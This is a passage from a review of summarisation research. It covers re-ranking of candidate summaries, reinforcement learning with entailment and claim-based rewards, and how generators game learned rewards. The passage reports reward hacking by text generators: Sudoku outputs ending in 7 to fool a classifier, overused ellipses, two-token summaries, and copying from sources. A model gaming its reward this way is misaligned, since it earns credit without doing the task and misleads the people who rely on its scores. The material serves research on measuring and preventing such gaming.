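> P(candidate i takes the next place) = e^(−Eᵢ) / Σ e^(−Eⱼ), summing over the candidates still without a place
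>
> loss = −log(product of these probabilities over all places)

Suppose three candidates, from best to worst by the target score, have energies of −1, 0 and 1. The best one ranks first with probability e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰ + e⁻¹) = 0.67, and the better of the remaining two then ranks second with probability 0.73. The whole order therefore has probability 0.49, and the loss is 0.72. If all three energies were equal, each of the six possible orders would have probability 1/6, and the loss would be 1.79.

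Like DPO, ListMLE ignores the size of score differences. Pernes and colleagues also tried a loss that compares two candidates at a time and accounts for the size of the difference. It did slightly worse, though most of the differences were not statistically significant.

The training candidates came from diverse beam search, which penalises candidates for repeating one another, but ordinary beam search worked better for testing. On validation articles from CNN/DailyMail, picking the candidate with the highest QuestEval score gave an average score of 45.72 with ordinary beam search and only slightly more, 45.88, with the most diverse setting. But the CTC consistency of the chosen summaries fell from 95.72 with ordinary beam search to 91.81 with the most diverse setting.

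### Transfer to other scores

The tables below give BART's scores without re-ranking, on a scale from 0 to 100, followed by changes from that baseline. They also include BRIO and CLIFF, two summarisers that use no re-ranking. BRIO was trained with an extra loss for ranking candidate summaries correctly, and CLIFF was trained to tell faithful summaries from artificially corrupted ones.

CNN/DailyMail:

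| | QuestEval | CTC consistency | CTC relevance | FactCC | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, no re-ranking | 43.28 | 95.01 | 61.75 | 55.68 | 40.52 |
| Exact, QuestEval | +2.46 | +0.45 | +0.31 | +2.58 | +0.24 |
| Exact, CTC consistency | +0.40 | +1.68 | +0.85 | +5.68 | −0.23 |
| Learned, QuestEval | +0.99 | +0.70 | +0.73 | +3.55 | +0.42 |
| Learned, CTC relevance | +0.50 | +0.92 | +1.65 | +4.60 | +0.33 |
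| Learned, CTC consistency + relevance | +0.51 | +1.14 | +1.57 | +5.99 | +0.17 |
| Learned, ROUGE-L | +0.32 | 0.00 | +0.41 | −0.73 | +1.23 |
| BRIO | +0.21 | −5.40 | −1.00 | −22.63 | +4.34 |
| CLIFF | 0.00 | −0.33 | −1.37 | +0.17 | +0.11 |

XSum:

| | QuestEval | CTC consistency | CTC relevance | FactCC | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, no re-ranking | 28.27 | 83.18 | 52.23 | 26.28 | 34.48 |
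| Exact, QuestEval | +4.01 | +0.13 | +0.34 | +0.30 | +0.05 |
| Exact, CTC consistency | +0.43 | +4.46 | +2.10 | +1.33 | +0.28 |
| Learned, QuestEval | +1.62 | +0.16 | +0.27 | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| Learned, CTC relevance | +0.33 | +2.31 | +2.57 | 0.00 | +0.55 |
| Learned, CTC consistency + relevance | +0.39 | +2.85 | +2.51 | +0.84 | +0.44 |
| Learned, ROUGE-L | +0.28 | +1.29 | +0.69 | +0.93 | +1.30 |
| CLIFF | +1.07 | −0.61 | −0.31 | −1.42 | +1.93 |

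Exact re-ranking by QuestEval on XSum is the clearest case of a gain largely limited to the target score. QuestEval rose from 28.27 to 32.28, while CTC consistency rose only from 83.18 to 83.31 and ROUGE-L from 34.48 to 34.53. No score fell, but a reader who saw only the QuestEval scores would greatly overestimate the improvement.

A one-point gain means different things on different scores, so the columns are hard to compare directly. Gains in QuestEval and CTC consistency can instead be expressed as shares of the largest gains the eight candidates allow, which the exact re-rankers show. On XSum, choosing by QuestEval achieved 3% of the possible gain in CTC consistency, and choosing by CTC consistency achieved 11% of the possible gain in QuestEval. On CNN/DailyMail, the shares were 27% and 16%. These percentages are inferred from the published averages. In the straight-line model of selection,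 they would equal the correlation between the two scores among candidates for one article, if beam search's first choice was average on both. QuestEval and CTC consistency therefore seem to rank summaries of the same article quite differently.

QuestEval's recall component may explain why so little carried over on XSum, since it dominates the score of a one-sentence summary. Re-ranking then favours the candidate that answers one more question, even if the source doesn't support its other details.

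Consistency re-ranking looks better on CNN/DailyMail, where it raised FactCC from 55.68 to 61.36 and lowered ROUGE-L only from 40.52 to 40.29. The re-ranker never used FactCC, so this is evidence that gains on one score transfer to another. It is weaker evidence of greater faithfulness, because FactCC and the re-ranker's consistency score both tend to favour text close to the source. A re-ranker that simply chose the candidate with the longest copied passages could produce the same pattern, including the nearly constant ROUGE-L. The published results don't show how much of the summaries was copied, but Pernes and colleagues released the candidates, so anyone can measure this or rescore them with newer checkers.

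#### BRIO's high ROUGE and low consistency

BRIO had the best ROUGE-L on CNN/DailyMail (44.86) but the lowest CTC consistency (89.61) and FactCC (33.05) of the systems compared. Its QuestEval score was slightly higher than BART's. Newer checkers also rate BRIO's summaries as less faithful. *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (Wang, Wang and Xu, 2026) reports AlignScores of 74.48 and 84.98 for two versions of BRIO, compared with 91.55 for BART. MiniCheck ranked the three systems in the same order.

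Scores can be compared safely only within a paper, because the same public version of BART had a FactCC score of 55.68 in one paper and 75.91 in the other.

### CTC relevance and its shared factor

On XSum, consistency re-ranking raised CTC relevance, the product of consistency and reference coverage, from 52.23 to 54.33. Dividing relevance by consistency shows that coverage fell from about 0.628 to 0.620, so the higher consistency accounts for the entire rise. If coverage had stayed at 0.628, relevance would have reached 55.03.

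The same division for other rows of the tables gives these approximate values for coverage:

| | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| BART, no re-ranking | 0.650 | 0.628 |
| Exact, QuestEval | 0.650 | 0.631 |
| Exact, CTC consistency | 0.647 | 0.620 |
| Learned, CTC relevance | 0.661 | 0.641 |
| BRIO | 0.678 | – |

These are inferences from published averages. A ratio of two averages gives more weight to summaries with higher consistency than an average of the ratios would, so a difference of a few thousandths means little. On XSum, a small fall in coverage may even be welcome, because many references contain details the article doesn't support.

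Only training on CTC relevance raised coverage noticeably. Choosing summaries by QuestEval left it almost unchanged, although QuestEval's recall half is meant to reward coverage. BRIO covered more of the reference than BART did, but its CTC relevance was a point lower because its consistency was poor. Reading CTC relevance as a measure of coverage alone would therefore put the two models in the wrong order.

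### Exact and learned re-rankers for QuestEval

On CNN/DailyMail, the learned QuestEval re-ranker scored 44.27 on QuestEval and the exact one scored 45.74, so the learned one achieved about 40% of the possible gain. But it improved every other measure in the table more than the exact re-ranker did. For example, it raised FactCC by 3.55 points compared with 2.58, and CTC consistency by 0.70 compared with 0.45.

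One explanation is that the learned re-ranker ignores some of QuestEval's noise, such as variation in how easy the generated questions happen to be. BERT can't easily predict this noise from the text, so it learns the more regular part of the score, which may be closer to real quality. Or BERT may have learned a simple feature that the other scores also reward, such as closeness to the source. The published averages are consistent with both explanations.

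The pattern does not appear on XSum. The learned re-ranker again achieved about 40% of the QuestEval gain, but its gains on the other measures were all below 0.3 points. Two were slightly larger than the exact re-ranker's and two were smaller. A learned re-ranker is therefore a good way to save time, but one result on one dataset is not enough evidence to recommend it as protection against gaming.

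### Another generator and more candidates

A re-ranker might have learned quirks of BART's writing that happen to correlate with a high target score. Pernes and colleagues tested this by applying the re-rankers, without retraining, to eight candidate summaries per article from PEGASUS, another pretrained summariser. The re-ranker trained on each target score still achieved the best result on that score, so the re-rankers had evidently learned to approximate the scores themselves.

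Gains carried over to other measures less consistently. On CNN/DailyMail, every re-ranker improved every score in the comparison. On XSum, the re-ranker trained on the sum of the CTC scores raised PEGASUS's CTC consistency from 82.02 to 83.89 but lowered its FactCC from 24.10 to 23.60. The re-rankers trained on QuestEval and on CTC relevance lowered FactCC more, to 22.94 and 22.57 respectively. None of the three lowered FactCC with BART's candidates. FactCC is not reliable enough on XSum to prove that the summaries became less faithful, but the results show that whether optimising one metric improves or worsens another can depend on the generator.

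Pernes and colleagues also varied the number of candidates on CNN/DailyMail. More candidates raised the score that each re-ranker was trained to imitate, though ROUGE-L improved only marginally. The gap between learned and exact re-ranking tended to widen, especially for ROUGE-L and CTC relevance, where exact re-ranking used the reference.

As the number of candidates grew, ROUGE-L fell for every system except the re-ranker trained on ROUGE-L. It fell even for BART without re-ranking, because each added candidate required a wider beam and wider beams lowered ROUGE-L by themselves. Selection therefore did not cause all of the fall.

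### Human judgements

Two linguists compared summaries of 30 articles from each dataset without knowing which system had produced them. The systems were BART, CLIFF, and the re-ranker trained on the sum of CTC consistency and CTC relevance. For each pair, the linguists chose the summary that was better on faithfulness, relevance and fluency, judging each separately, or declared a tie. The table shows how often they preferred each system. The remaining comparisons were ties.

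| | Faithfulness | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail: re-ranker – BART | 13% – 7% | 30% – 18% | 24% – 18% |
| CNN/DailyMail: re-ranker – CLIFF | 12% – 20% | 45% – 35% | 32% – 27% |
| CNN/DailyMail: CLIFF – BART | 17% – 18% | 33% – 43% | 33% – 27% |
| XSum: re-ranker – BART | 15% – 13% | 12% – 12% | 30% – 7% |
| XSum: re-ranker – CLIFF | 10% – 27% | 8% – 28% | 7% – 8% |
| XSum: CLIFF – BART | 25% – 12% | 32% – 5% | 27% – 5% |

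The comparison with BART is the best test of re-ranking, because both systems used the same model. On CNN/DailyMail, the judges preferred the re-ranker on all three qualities. But on faithfulness, about eight of 60 judgements favoured the re-ranker and four favoured BART, which is weak evidence of a real improvement.

On XSum, the re-ranker raised CTC consistency by 2.85 points over the whole test set, but the judges saw practically no difference in faithfulness or relevance. They found its summaries more fluent, although it had not been trained to select for fluency. Pernes and colleagues suggest that the CTC scores or the re-ranker may have a built-in bias towards fluent text.

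CLIFF did clearly better on XSum, where the judges preferred it for faithfulness in 27% of comparisons and the re-ranker in 10%. However, CTC consistency was higher for the re-ranker on 22 of the 30 articles, averaging 83.9 against CLIFF's 80.2. Re-ranking therefore raised the target score on these articles, but the score was a poor measure of faithfulness as the judges saw it.

Optimisation alone doesn't explain that failure, because CTC consistency also rated CLIFF below ordinary BART on XSum, although the judges preferred CLIFF and nobody had optimised either system against the score. Re-ranking selected for an error the metric already made. QuestEval ranked CLIFF above both BART and the re-ranker on XSum, as the judges did, but there were too few articles for this to be a reason to prefer QuestEval as an optimisation target.

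Summaries with small but decisive errors can score higher on CTC consistency than correct ones. One article described a soldier who had survived an avalanche and was in a coma. The re-ranker chose a summary that said he had been declared dead, which scored 85.7, while CLIFF's summary correctly described him as comatose and scored 81.5. Another article was about Portugal offering citizenship to descendants of Jews it had once driven out. BART's first choice got this right and scored 86.8, but the re-ranker replaced it with a summary about "descendants of Jews who fled to Portugal", which scored 93.1.

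Both judges found CLIFF's summary more faithful than the re-ranker's for only three XSum articles, and the re-ranker's summary contained an obvious error each time. CTC consistency scored the faulty summary higher in two of the three cases. The learned re-ranker did slightly better than CTC consistency, its target, giving CLIFF's summary the lower energy in two cases. However, it could not select CLIFF's summaries because BART had not generated them.

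#### Do broad gains rule out loopholes?

Training the re-ranker on one score generally improved the others too. Pernes and colleagues suggest that it may therefore have learned a useful measure of quality instead of exploiting loopholes in the target score. This interpretation is plausible on CNN/DailyMail, where even ROUGE-L usually rose and the judges tended to prefer the re-ranked summaries.

But agreement between scores is weak evidence when they share a component, as the two CTC scores do, or when both favour copying, as CTC consistency and FactCC probably do. Exploiting a shared loophole would raise both scores. Choosing the best of eight summaries also gives little opportunity to exploit loopholes that training against the same score could still find. On XSum, gains transferred mostly between the two CTC scores, and the judges saw no clear gain in faithfulness. Pernes and colleagues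 conclude that developers should be careful with re-ranking when summaries reword their source heavily.

### Other re-ranking studies

Weak scores limited re-ranking from the start. Falke and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, used entailment models to choose among alternative summaries and found that models trained on ordinary inference data were not yet good enough. Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Consistency for Text Summarization with Energy Functions*, report that re-ranking by energy scores during sampling eased the trade-off between accuracy and consistency on XSum and CNN/DailyMail.

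Selecting for general quality can also help. *SummaReranker* (2022) describes a re-ranker trained on several reference-based scores, including ROUGE. Three raters compared the summaries it selected with PEGASUS's top-ranked summaries on 50 examples from each of three datasets, and on average they more often judged the re-ranked summary more faithful. But when Pernes and colleagues tested the re-ranker, the summaries it selected had almost the same CTC consistency as BART's on both datasets.

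#### The effect of the baseline on ROUGE

The closest recent parallel comes from Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*. Their own method combines a faithfulness score with agreement among candidates, but they also tested re-ranking by a faithfulness score alone, with 16 candidates per article. The two scores, FENICE and FIZZ, both split a summary into small factual claims and check each one against the source. These are the results on XSum, where a dash marks the score used for selection:

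| Candidates | Selection | FENICE | FIZZ | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, PEGASUS and T5, random sampling | None | 45.67 | 16.91 | 30.60 |
| | FENICE | – | 28.84 | 30.96 |
| | FIZZ | 64.70 | – | 30.56 |
| BART, PEGASUS and T5, diverse beam search | None | 54.74 | 25.05 | 34.64 |
| | FENICE | – | 33.23 | 30.04 |
| | FIZZ | 65.08 | – | 29.53 |
| Llama-3, random sampling | None | 88.04 | 22.11 | 13.19 |
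| | FENICE | – | 27.38 | 13.19 |
| | FIZZ | 90.41 | – | 13.19 |

Selecting summaries by either QuestEval or CTC consistency raised the other score, often by a lot. Because the two metrics work in much the same way, this is weaker evidence of improved faithfulness than a similar gain on an unrelated score would be.

Faithfulness re-ranking lowered ROUGE-L by four to five points with diverse beam search but barely lowered it with random sampling. This is probably because beam search's own choice has an unusually high ROUGE-L to begin with, an advantage that a single random sample lacks. After re-ranking, the older models' summaries scored between 29.5 and 31.0 with both kinds of candidates. A fall in ROUGE after re-ranking may therefore reflect the baseline more than damage from the faithfulness score. The researchers' human evaluation did not include these single-score re-rankers, so it can't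 settle the question.

#### Selecting sentences instead of whole summaries

A selection method can also combine sentences from different candidates. Wang and colleagues split 12 candidates into sentences and assembled a new summary from them, favouring sentences with a high MiniCheck score and a high overlap with the source, and avoiding repetition. On CNN/DailyMail, this raised BART's AlignScore, which was not used for selection, from 91.55 to 94.63, while ROUGE-1 fell from 44.09 to 39.18. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, AlignScore rose from 75.08 to 79.56 and ROUGE-1 fell from 38.98 to 26.40.

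People preferred the assembled summaries, despite their lower ROUGE scores, in 61 of 100 comparisons and the original output in 26. They also rated the assembled summaries higher for faithfulness (4.47 against 4.03 out of 5) and relevance (4.34 against 3.71), though slightly lower for coherence. Only one student judged each comparison. The selection also rewarded overlap with the source, so the result doesn't show how well selecting by MiniCheck alone would have worked.

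Extra candidates helped more when there was more room for improvement. Increasing the number of candidates from 8 to 12 raised BART's AlignScore on CNN/DailyMail by only 0.35 points. On Multi-News, where each summary covers several articles, the same increase raised the AlignScore of PRIMERA, a multi-document summariser, from 67.39 to 71.27.

#### Support from the source and choice of content

Support from the source can be a poor guide to what belongs in a summary. *FactReranker* (2023) tests a rule for radiology reports that chooses the candidate summary whose medical facts best match those in the full report. The rule ranked candidates worse than any other method tested, including the generator's own probabilities, when judged by the facts in the reference summary. The facts in a full report differ considerably from those in its summary.

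A target score that includes coverage can address this. In *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025) generated nine summaries of political opinion articles with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and selected among them using a different language model's ratings of coverage and faithfulness. The selected summaries also had higher AlignScores, which were not used in the selection. When people compared the main points in the summaries with those in the articles, the average number of correctly included points per summary rose from 1.34 to 1.54, while unsupported points fell only from 0.77 to 0.74. The selected summaries also copied less, with density falling from 1.82 to 1.45, so copying can't explain the gains.

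## Training summarisers on entailment and other learned rewards

Training changes the generator itself, so its summaries may differ from all the texts on which researchers compared the score with human judgement. In published experiments, such training has produced summaries that people found much more faithful, but also summaries only two words long.

### An entailment reward on XSum

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, worked mainly on XSum, where ordinary training teaches models to invent details. They first trained their main summariser, a version of T5 with 11 billion parameters, on XSum's reference summaries. They then applied reinforcement learning, a stage that needed no references.

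The reward came from a second T5 model of the same size, trained on an inference dataset to output "1" if one text entails another and "0" if it doesn't. It read the whole article and the finished summary, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "1". A KL penalty with weight α kept the summariser near its starting point, so training maximised the average of:

> (1 − α) × log P(entailment) − α × log(P(summary)/P₀(summary))

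For this reward, the exact solution to KL-penalised training has a simple form:

> P(summary) is proportional to P₀(summary) × P(entailment)^((1 − α)/α)

The exponent is 9 for α = 0.1 and 4 for α = 0.2. Compared with a summary that is certain to be entailed, one with an entailment probability of 0.5 becomes 512 times less likely under the lighter penalty and 16 times less likely under the heavier one. Two summaries with entailment probabilities close to 1 keep the relative chances they had before training. Ideally, the reward filters the starting model's output and otherwise preserves its choice of content. But the summaries most likely to be entailed are often those that contain the least information.

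Roit and colleagues trained one version with α = 0.1 and a sampling temperature of 1, and another with α = 0.2 and a temperature of 0.3. A lower temperature makes the model choose its most probable words more often, so α is not the only difference between the versions. The table also includes a model trained in the ordinary way on only the 60% of XSum references that the entailment model accepted. For the human ratings, three people answered yes-or-no questions about each system's summaries of 100 articles.

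| | Starting model | Filtered references | Heavier penalty | Lighter penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the entailment model | 63.9% | 74.5% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Q² (held-out faithfulness score) | 41.1 | 43.0 | 48.4 | 54.8 |
| ROUGE-1 | 45.3 | 43.8 | 44.8 | 41.8 |
| Average length (tokens) | 21.7 | 20.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Coverage | 68.9% | 69.2% | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Density | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
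| People: faithful | 27.3% | 31.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| People: captures the main idea | 61.6% | 61.3% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| People: concise | 35.0% | 34.3% | 45.3% | 61.0% |
| People: comprehensible | 99.0% | 96.3% | 98.0% | 98.7% |

With the lighter penalty, the share of summaries that the entailment model accepted rose by 31 percentage points, and the share that people found faithful rose by 29. The entailment model was far too lenient, but by about the same amount before and after training, so the gain transferred unusually well to human ratings. With the heavier penalty, the model's acceptance rate rose by 19 points, but the share that people found faithful rose by only 12. Scores on Q², which generates and answers questions much as QuestEval does, also rose, although Q² was not used in training.

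The published margins of error for the human ratings, about five or six points, assume that all 300 answers per system are independent. But three people judged each summary, and their answers about the same summary are not independent. With only 100 independent judgements, the margins would be up to ten points. The lighter-penalty model's gains in faithfulness and relevance are large enough to hold with these wider margins, but the heavier-penalty model's gain in relevance may not be.

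ROUGE-1 fell by 3.6 points under the lighter penalty, but that is weak evidence about quality here. ROUGE-1 rewards overlap with the reference summaries, and the raters found only 23.6% of those faithful, a lower share than for any system they judged.

The summariser also did not learn to copy whole passages. A density of 0.98 means the average copied passage was still only about one word long. Coverage rises naturally when invented names and places disappear. In further runs at each penalty strength, a lower temperature gave summaries with more of the article's words but a lower acceptance rate, so using the article's words was not enough to earn the reward. The result may differ for long answers, since *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports that generators exploit faithfulness rewards by copying from retrieved passages.

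*Multi-Dimensional Optimization for Text Summarization via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that an entailment reward can't measure fluency or coherence, so its method rewards them too. In the XSum experiment, the starting model already wrote well, and comprehensibility barely changed.

### Details lost and errors left

The lighter-penalty summaries were 18% shorter than the starting model's. To see how summaries changed during training, Roit and colleagues tracked the heavier-penalty model's summaries of 200 articles and examined 60 cases where the entailment model's classification changed, mostly from not entailed to entailed. In 27, the summary had lost a detail, such as a place or time. In 13, a broader phrase had replaced a specific one, as when astronauts who "have landed in Florida" became ones who "have returned to Earth". In 16, the summary made a different claim.

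Some of the lost details were presumably unsupported, but others may have been correct. The human ratings can't show how many, because a summary that dropped a correct but secondary detail could still do well on both the question about capturing the main idea and the conciseness question, which penalised details that were not central. This matters little for one-sentence news summaries, but a developer who trains a model to write longer ones should measure how many supported facts disappear.

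By majority vote, the raters still found 39 of the lighter-penalty model's 100 summaries unfaithful. In 28 of these, the fault was a small addition, usually a name, number, place or role. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, which was true but not in the article. Perhaps because it relied on its own knowledge, the entailment model accepted most of these additions, so more training on the same reward can't remove them.

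Gains and losses were smaller on Reddit posts, where the entailment model already accepted 94.1% of the starting model's summaries. Training raised acceptance to 99.4% and Q² from 74.3 to 77.6, while ROUGE-1 fell from 36.8 to 36.6. When Roit and colleagues applied the Reddit-trained model to CNN/DailyMail without retraining, acceptance rose from 92.5% to 95.0% and Q² from 69.5 to 71.1. They collected no human ratings for either dataset. Stiennon and colleagues' summariser, trained on human preferences, wrote Reddit summaries a third longer than the starting model's, with almost the same acceptance rate and Q².

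### The size of the summariser and the quality of the judge

Roit and colleagues repeated the heavier-penalty training with summarisers of 220 million, 770 million and 11 billion parameters. Acceptance rose for all three, but the smallest model did so by writing summaries half as long as the references. Roit and colleagues suggest that larger models can more easily satisfy both the reward and the penalty. A larger starting model may also give uninformative summaries a lower probability, which would make the KL penalty a better safeguard.

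The reward model had 11 billion parameters throughout, so this experiment doesn't show how its size matters. Song, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, provide a closer test, although they used DPO. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on pairs of summaries that another language model had rated, and varied only the ratings:

| Source of the ratings | Correlation with human ratings | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
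|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 0.864 | 0.583 | 0.450 |
| 8-billion model, one overall rating | 0.358 | 0.836 | 0.594 | 0.453 |
| 70-billion model, one overall rating | 0.470 | 0.878 | 0.595 | 0.514 |
| 70-billion model, separate qualities | 0.589 | 0.889 | 0.581 | 0.516 |
| 70-billion model, checking sentences and key facts | 0.649 | 0.931 | 0.614 | 0.659 |

Training on the small judge's ratings lowered faithfulness, but training on the same kind of rating from the large judge raised it. The gains in the last row may be somewhat inflated because the automatic evaluation probably checked sentences and key facts in a similar way.

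### Three causes of reward gaming

A reward model can be highly accurate on its own test set and still fail when used to train a generator. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) traces such failures to annotation noise, naturally occurring spurious correlations and covariate shift. The generators in the study were small, and they were first trained in the ordinary way, then with reinforcement learning under a KL penalty.

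Pang and colleagues used Sudoku to study annotation noise, because a program can check whether a completed grid is valid. The generator received the first 36 to 80 cells and had to fill in the rest. A classifier trained on a million grids, half of them labelled valid, supplied the reward. They deliberately mislabelled 500 invalid grids as valid. All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid did. The classifier was right on 99.3% of its test examples, but it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that they tried. After ordinary training, the generator completed 74.7% of grids correctly. Under reinforcement learning, about 85% of its grids ended in 7 and the average reward exceeded 0.8, but fewer than 15% were valid.

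The mislabelled grids made up only 0.05% of the data, but they did so much damage because they shared a feature that the generator could easily produce. The equivalent in faithfulness data would be annotators who regularly accept unsupported statements that they know to be true. A generator trained on their judgements could learn to add background facts, such as O'Malley's job title. Roit and colleagues, however, attribute that kind of error to the entailment model's stored knowledge.

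Spurious correlations also arise when every label is correct. For Chinese-to-English translation, Pang and colleagues trained a reward model on expert annotations to predict whether each word was free of errors. The experts had marked no error on 98.3% of ellipses ("..."), which is reasonable because an ellipsis is seldom a mistake in itself. During reinforcement learning, the share of translations containing an ellipsis rose above three-quarters. BLEU never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 after ordinary training. In other runs the model overused "conduct" or "in accordance with", so banning one overused expression may only lead the model to overuse another.

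Copying fits this second cause best, because a checker can learn to favour it from accurate labels. More careful annotation therefore wouldn't help, but the checker might stop associating copying with faithfulness if its training data included many faithful paraphrases and many unfaithful summaries with long copied passages.

Covariate shift occurs when the generator produces kinds of text that were missing from the reward model's training data. Pang and colleagues demonstrated it on AgreeSum, a task in which a summary must be faithful to every article in a group. Their faithfulness classifier was 79% accurate, but the shortest summary in its training data was seven tokens long, and more than 90% of the trained generator's summaries had at most two tokens. The very short summaries from Roit and colleagues' smallest model are a milder case of the same failure, and the high scores that Ramprasad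 and Wallace found for empty phrases probably have the same cause.

Covariate shift only partly explains the two-token summaries. Pang and colleagues concede that an almost empty summary can count as faithful, so even a perfect faithfulness judge might accept it. Adding correctly labelled short summaries to the training data would not solve the problem. The reward also needs to include coverage, or at least a minimum length.

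A KL penalty did not prevent the ellipses, and in another translation experiment even a strong penalty left a problem with repetition. Pang and colleagues consider it effective to keep collecting human judgements of the generator's latest outputs and retraining the reward model on them. This can correct undeserved high scores whatever their cause, but its main drawback is that it is expensive. They also cite experiments on games and control tasks in which more capable agents exploited faulty rewards more. This finding seems to conflict with the collapse of Roit and colleagues' smallest model, but their larger summarisers were also anchored to larger starting models.

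### Rewarding usefulness instead of faithfulness

A summariser can also learn from how useful its summaries are for a later task, which makes faithfulness the off-target measure. Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to keep a running summary of limited length while reading a scientific paper or following a conversation. Another model then used the summary to answer questions about the paper or to continue the conversation. The full method combines a reward for success at the task with two further rewards, each averaged over tokens:

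> Sufficiency = log P(target | summary) − log P(target | no summary)
>
> Consistency = log P(summary | previous summary and new text) − log P(summary | no context)

The target is the information needed later, such as the right answers or the user's actual goals. The sufficiency reward can favour a summary that invents something. For example, if a summary correctly guesses that a user prefers short replies, the target becomes more probable even though the user never mentioned that preference. The consistency reward discourages such guesses because an unsupported claim is usually no more probable with the context than without it.

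Jeong and colleagues rejected the reverse calculation, which measures how well the summary predicts the original text. Adding a fabricated sentence to a good summary may not worsen that prediction. *SUMONE* (2026) does reward reconstruction of the original, but it counts both how much of the original a model recovers and how much of the recovered text is correct. It also penalises length, since reconstruction alone may favour overly long summaries.

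GPT-4.1 checked the final summaries claim by claim. It also rated, from 1 to 10, how well each update of a paper's summary kept earlier content while adding new material. The last column shows the test score as a percentage of the maximum, with one point for a right answer, none for abstaining and minus a third of a point for a wrong answer.

| Rewards | Fabricated or distorted claims, conversations | Supported claims per summary, conversations | Fabricated or distorted claims, papers | Update consistency, papers | Test score, papers |
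|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 11.04% | 18.7 | 0.50% | 6.16 | 31.3 |
| Task | 7.04% | 23.1 | 0.65% | 6.44 | 54.4 |
| Task and sufficiency | 6.48% | 22.0 | 0.56% | 5.99 | 51.5 |
| Sufficiency and consistency | 10.53% | 20.5 | 0.78% | 6.04 | 50.3 |
| All three | 4.27% | 40.3 | 1.06% | 7.55 | 66.4 |

Removing the consistency reward raised the error rate in conversations from 4.27% to 6.48% and lowered update consistency on papers from 7.55 to 5.99. The error rate on papers fell from 1.06% to 0.56%, though both figures are low. Jeong and colleagues did not train on sufficiency alone, and the model trained on task and sufficiency still made fewer errors in conversations than the untrained one. The results therefore show that rewarding useful information protects faithfulness less well when nothing rewards grounding in the source, but not that it makes summaries less faithful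 than before training. The consistency reward was not enough by itself either, since the error rate in conversations remained at 10.53% without the task reward.

Training on the task reward alone produced a clearer mismatch between reward and usefulness. In conversations, this reward was a rating of how accurately the final summary described the user. The task-only model reached 8.79 out of 10, close to the full method's 9.00. Yet an assistant that used its summaries scored 0.30 points lower on user satisfaction than the same assistant with no summary. Jeong and colleagues attribute this to errors and omissions partway through the conversation, which misled the assistant but had little effect on the final rating.

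*MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports that faithfulness fell during training on medical reasoning. Rewarding only correct outcomes raised the correctness rating by 0.60 but lowered the factual support rating by 0.43. The composite score still rose from 3.42 to 3.65, so the decline was not visible from that score alone. With a faithfulness reward added, factual support reached 4.55, compared with 2.82 under the outcome reward alone, and correctness was almost the same under both.

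### Rewards that count claims

Rewards that measure both support and coverage can avoid the loss of detail seen on XSum. In *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. GPT-4o extracted claims from each conversation and each note, so no clinician had to write a reference note. The reward was the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the note's claims that the conversation supports) and recall (the share of the conversation's claims that the note contains).

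On a dataset not used in training, precision rose from 0.886 to 0.908 and recall from 0.652 to 0.697. GPT-5 rated the trained model's notes as more complete and concise than the starting model's and counted fewer hallucinations in them, but its preferences on factuality were almost evenly split. The evidence for better coverage is therefore stronger than the evidence for better faithfulness. GPT-5 is also only a partly independent judge, because it comes from the same developer as GPT-4o.

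Rewarding a model for including more facts can make its answers less relevant. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a study of long answers, rewards for accuracy and detail raised both, but the trained model's answers won only 36.9% of comparisons with the original model's because they included more true statements of little relevance to the question. Replacing the detail reward with one for relevance raised the win rate to 54.4%.

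Combining several qualities into one reward can also hide a shift between them. In Song and colleagues' best run with the 8-billion-parameter model, conciseness rose by 0.209 and completeness by only 0.031. Liu, Ding and Henao later found in *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) that the public version of that model favoured conciseness even when prompted for completeness. They trained their own models on completeness and conciseness, with prompts that specified which to prioritise. A different automatic judge confirmed the improvement for their Llama model, and faithfulness stayed high although the main experiments did not reward it. ROUGE and BERTScore rose less.

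*Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) describes a summariser that condenses partial solutions to mathematics problems so that another model can continue them. Training the summariser on a length penalty alone kept almost every summary within the limit, but the other model's accuracy fell sharply. Accuracy improved when the reward also measured how useful the summaries were.

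Human readers can easily spot some reward gaming that automatic measures miss. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) reports that two of its researchers read 200 randomly chosen summaries to check whether the model was repeating topic words to raise its reward, and found no such pattern. If 2% of summaries had this problem, a random sample of 200 would include at least one of them about 98% of the time, though the readers would still have to recognise it.

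## Training long answers on the share of supported sentences

Search engines and assistants often retrieve a few passages and use them to write an answer of several sentences. A natural reward for training such a system is the share of its sentences that a checker marks as supported by the passages. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Hoang Pham and colleagues trained models on this reward and found that the models raised their scores by copying from the passages, writing less, stating the obvious or declining to answer.

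### How copying raises the reward

For an answer of n sentences, the reward is:

> R = (number of sentences the checker accepts) / n

The checker was a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck. It accepted a sentence if it gave a probability of at least 0.5 that the passages supported that sentence.

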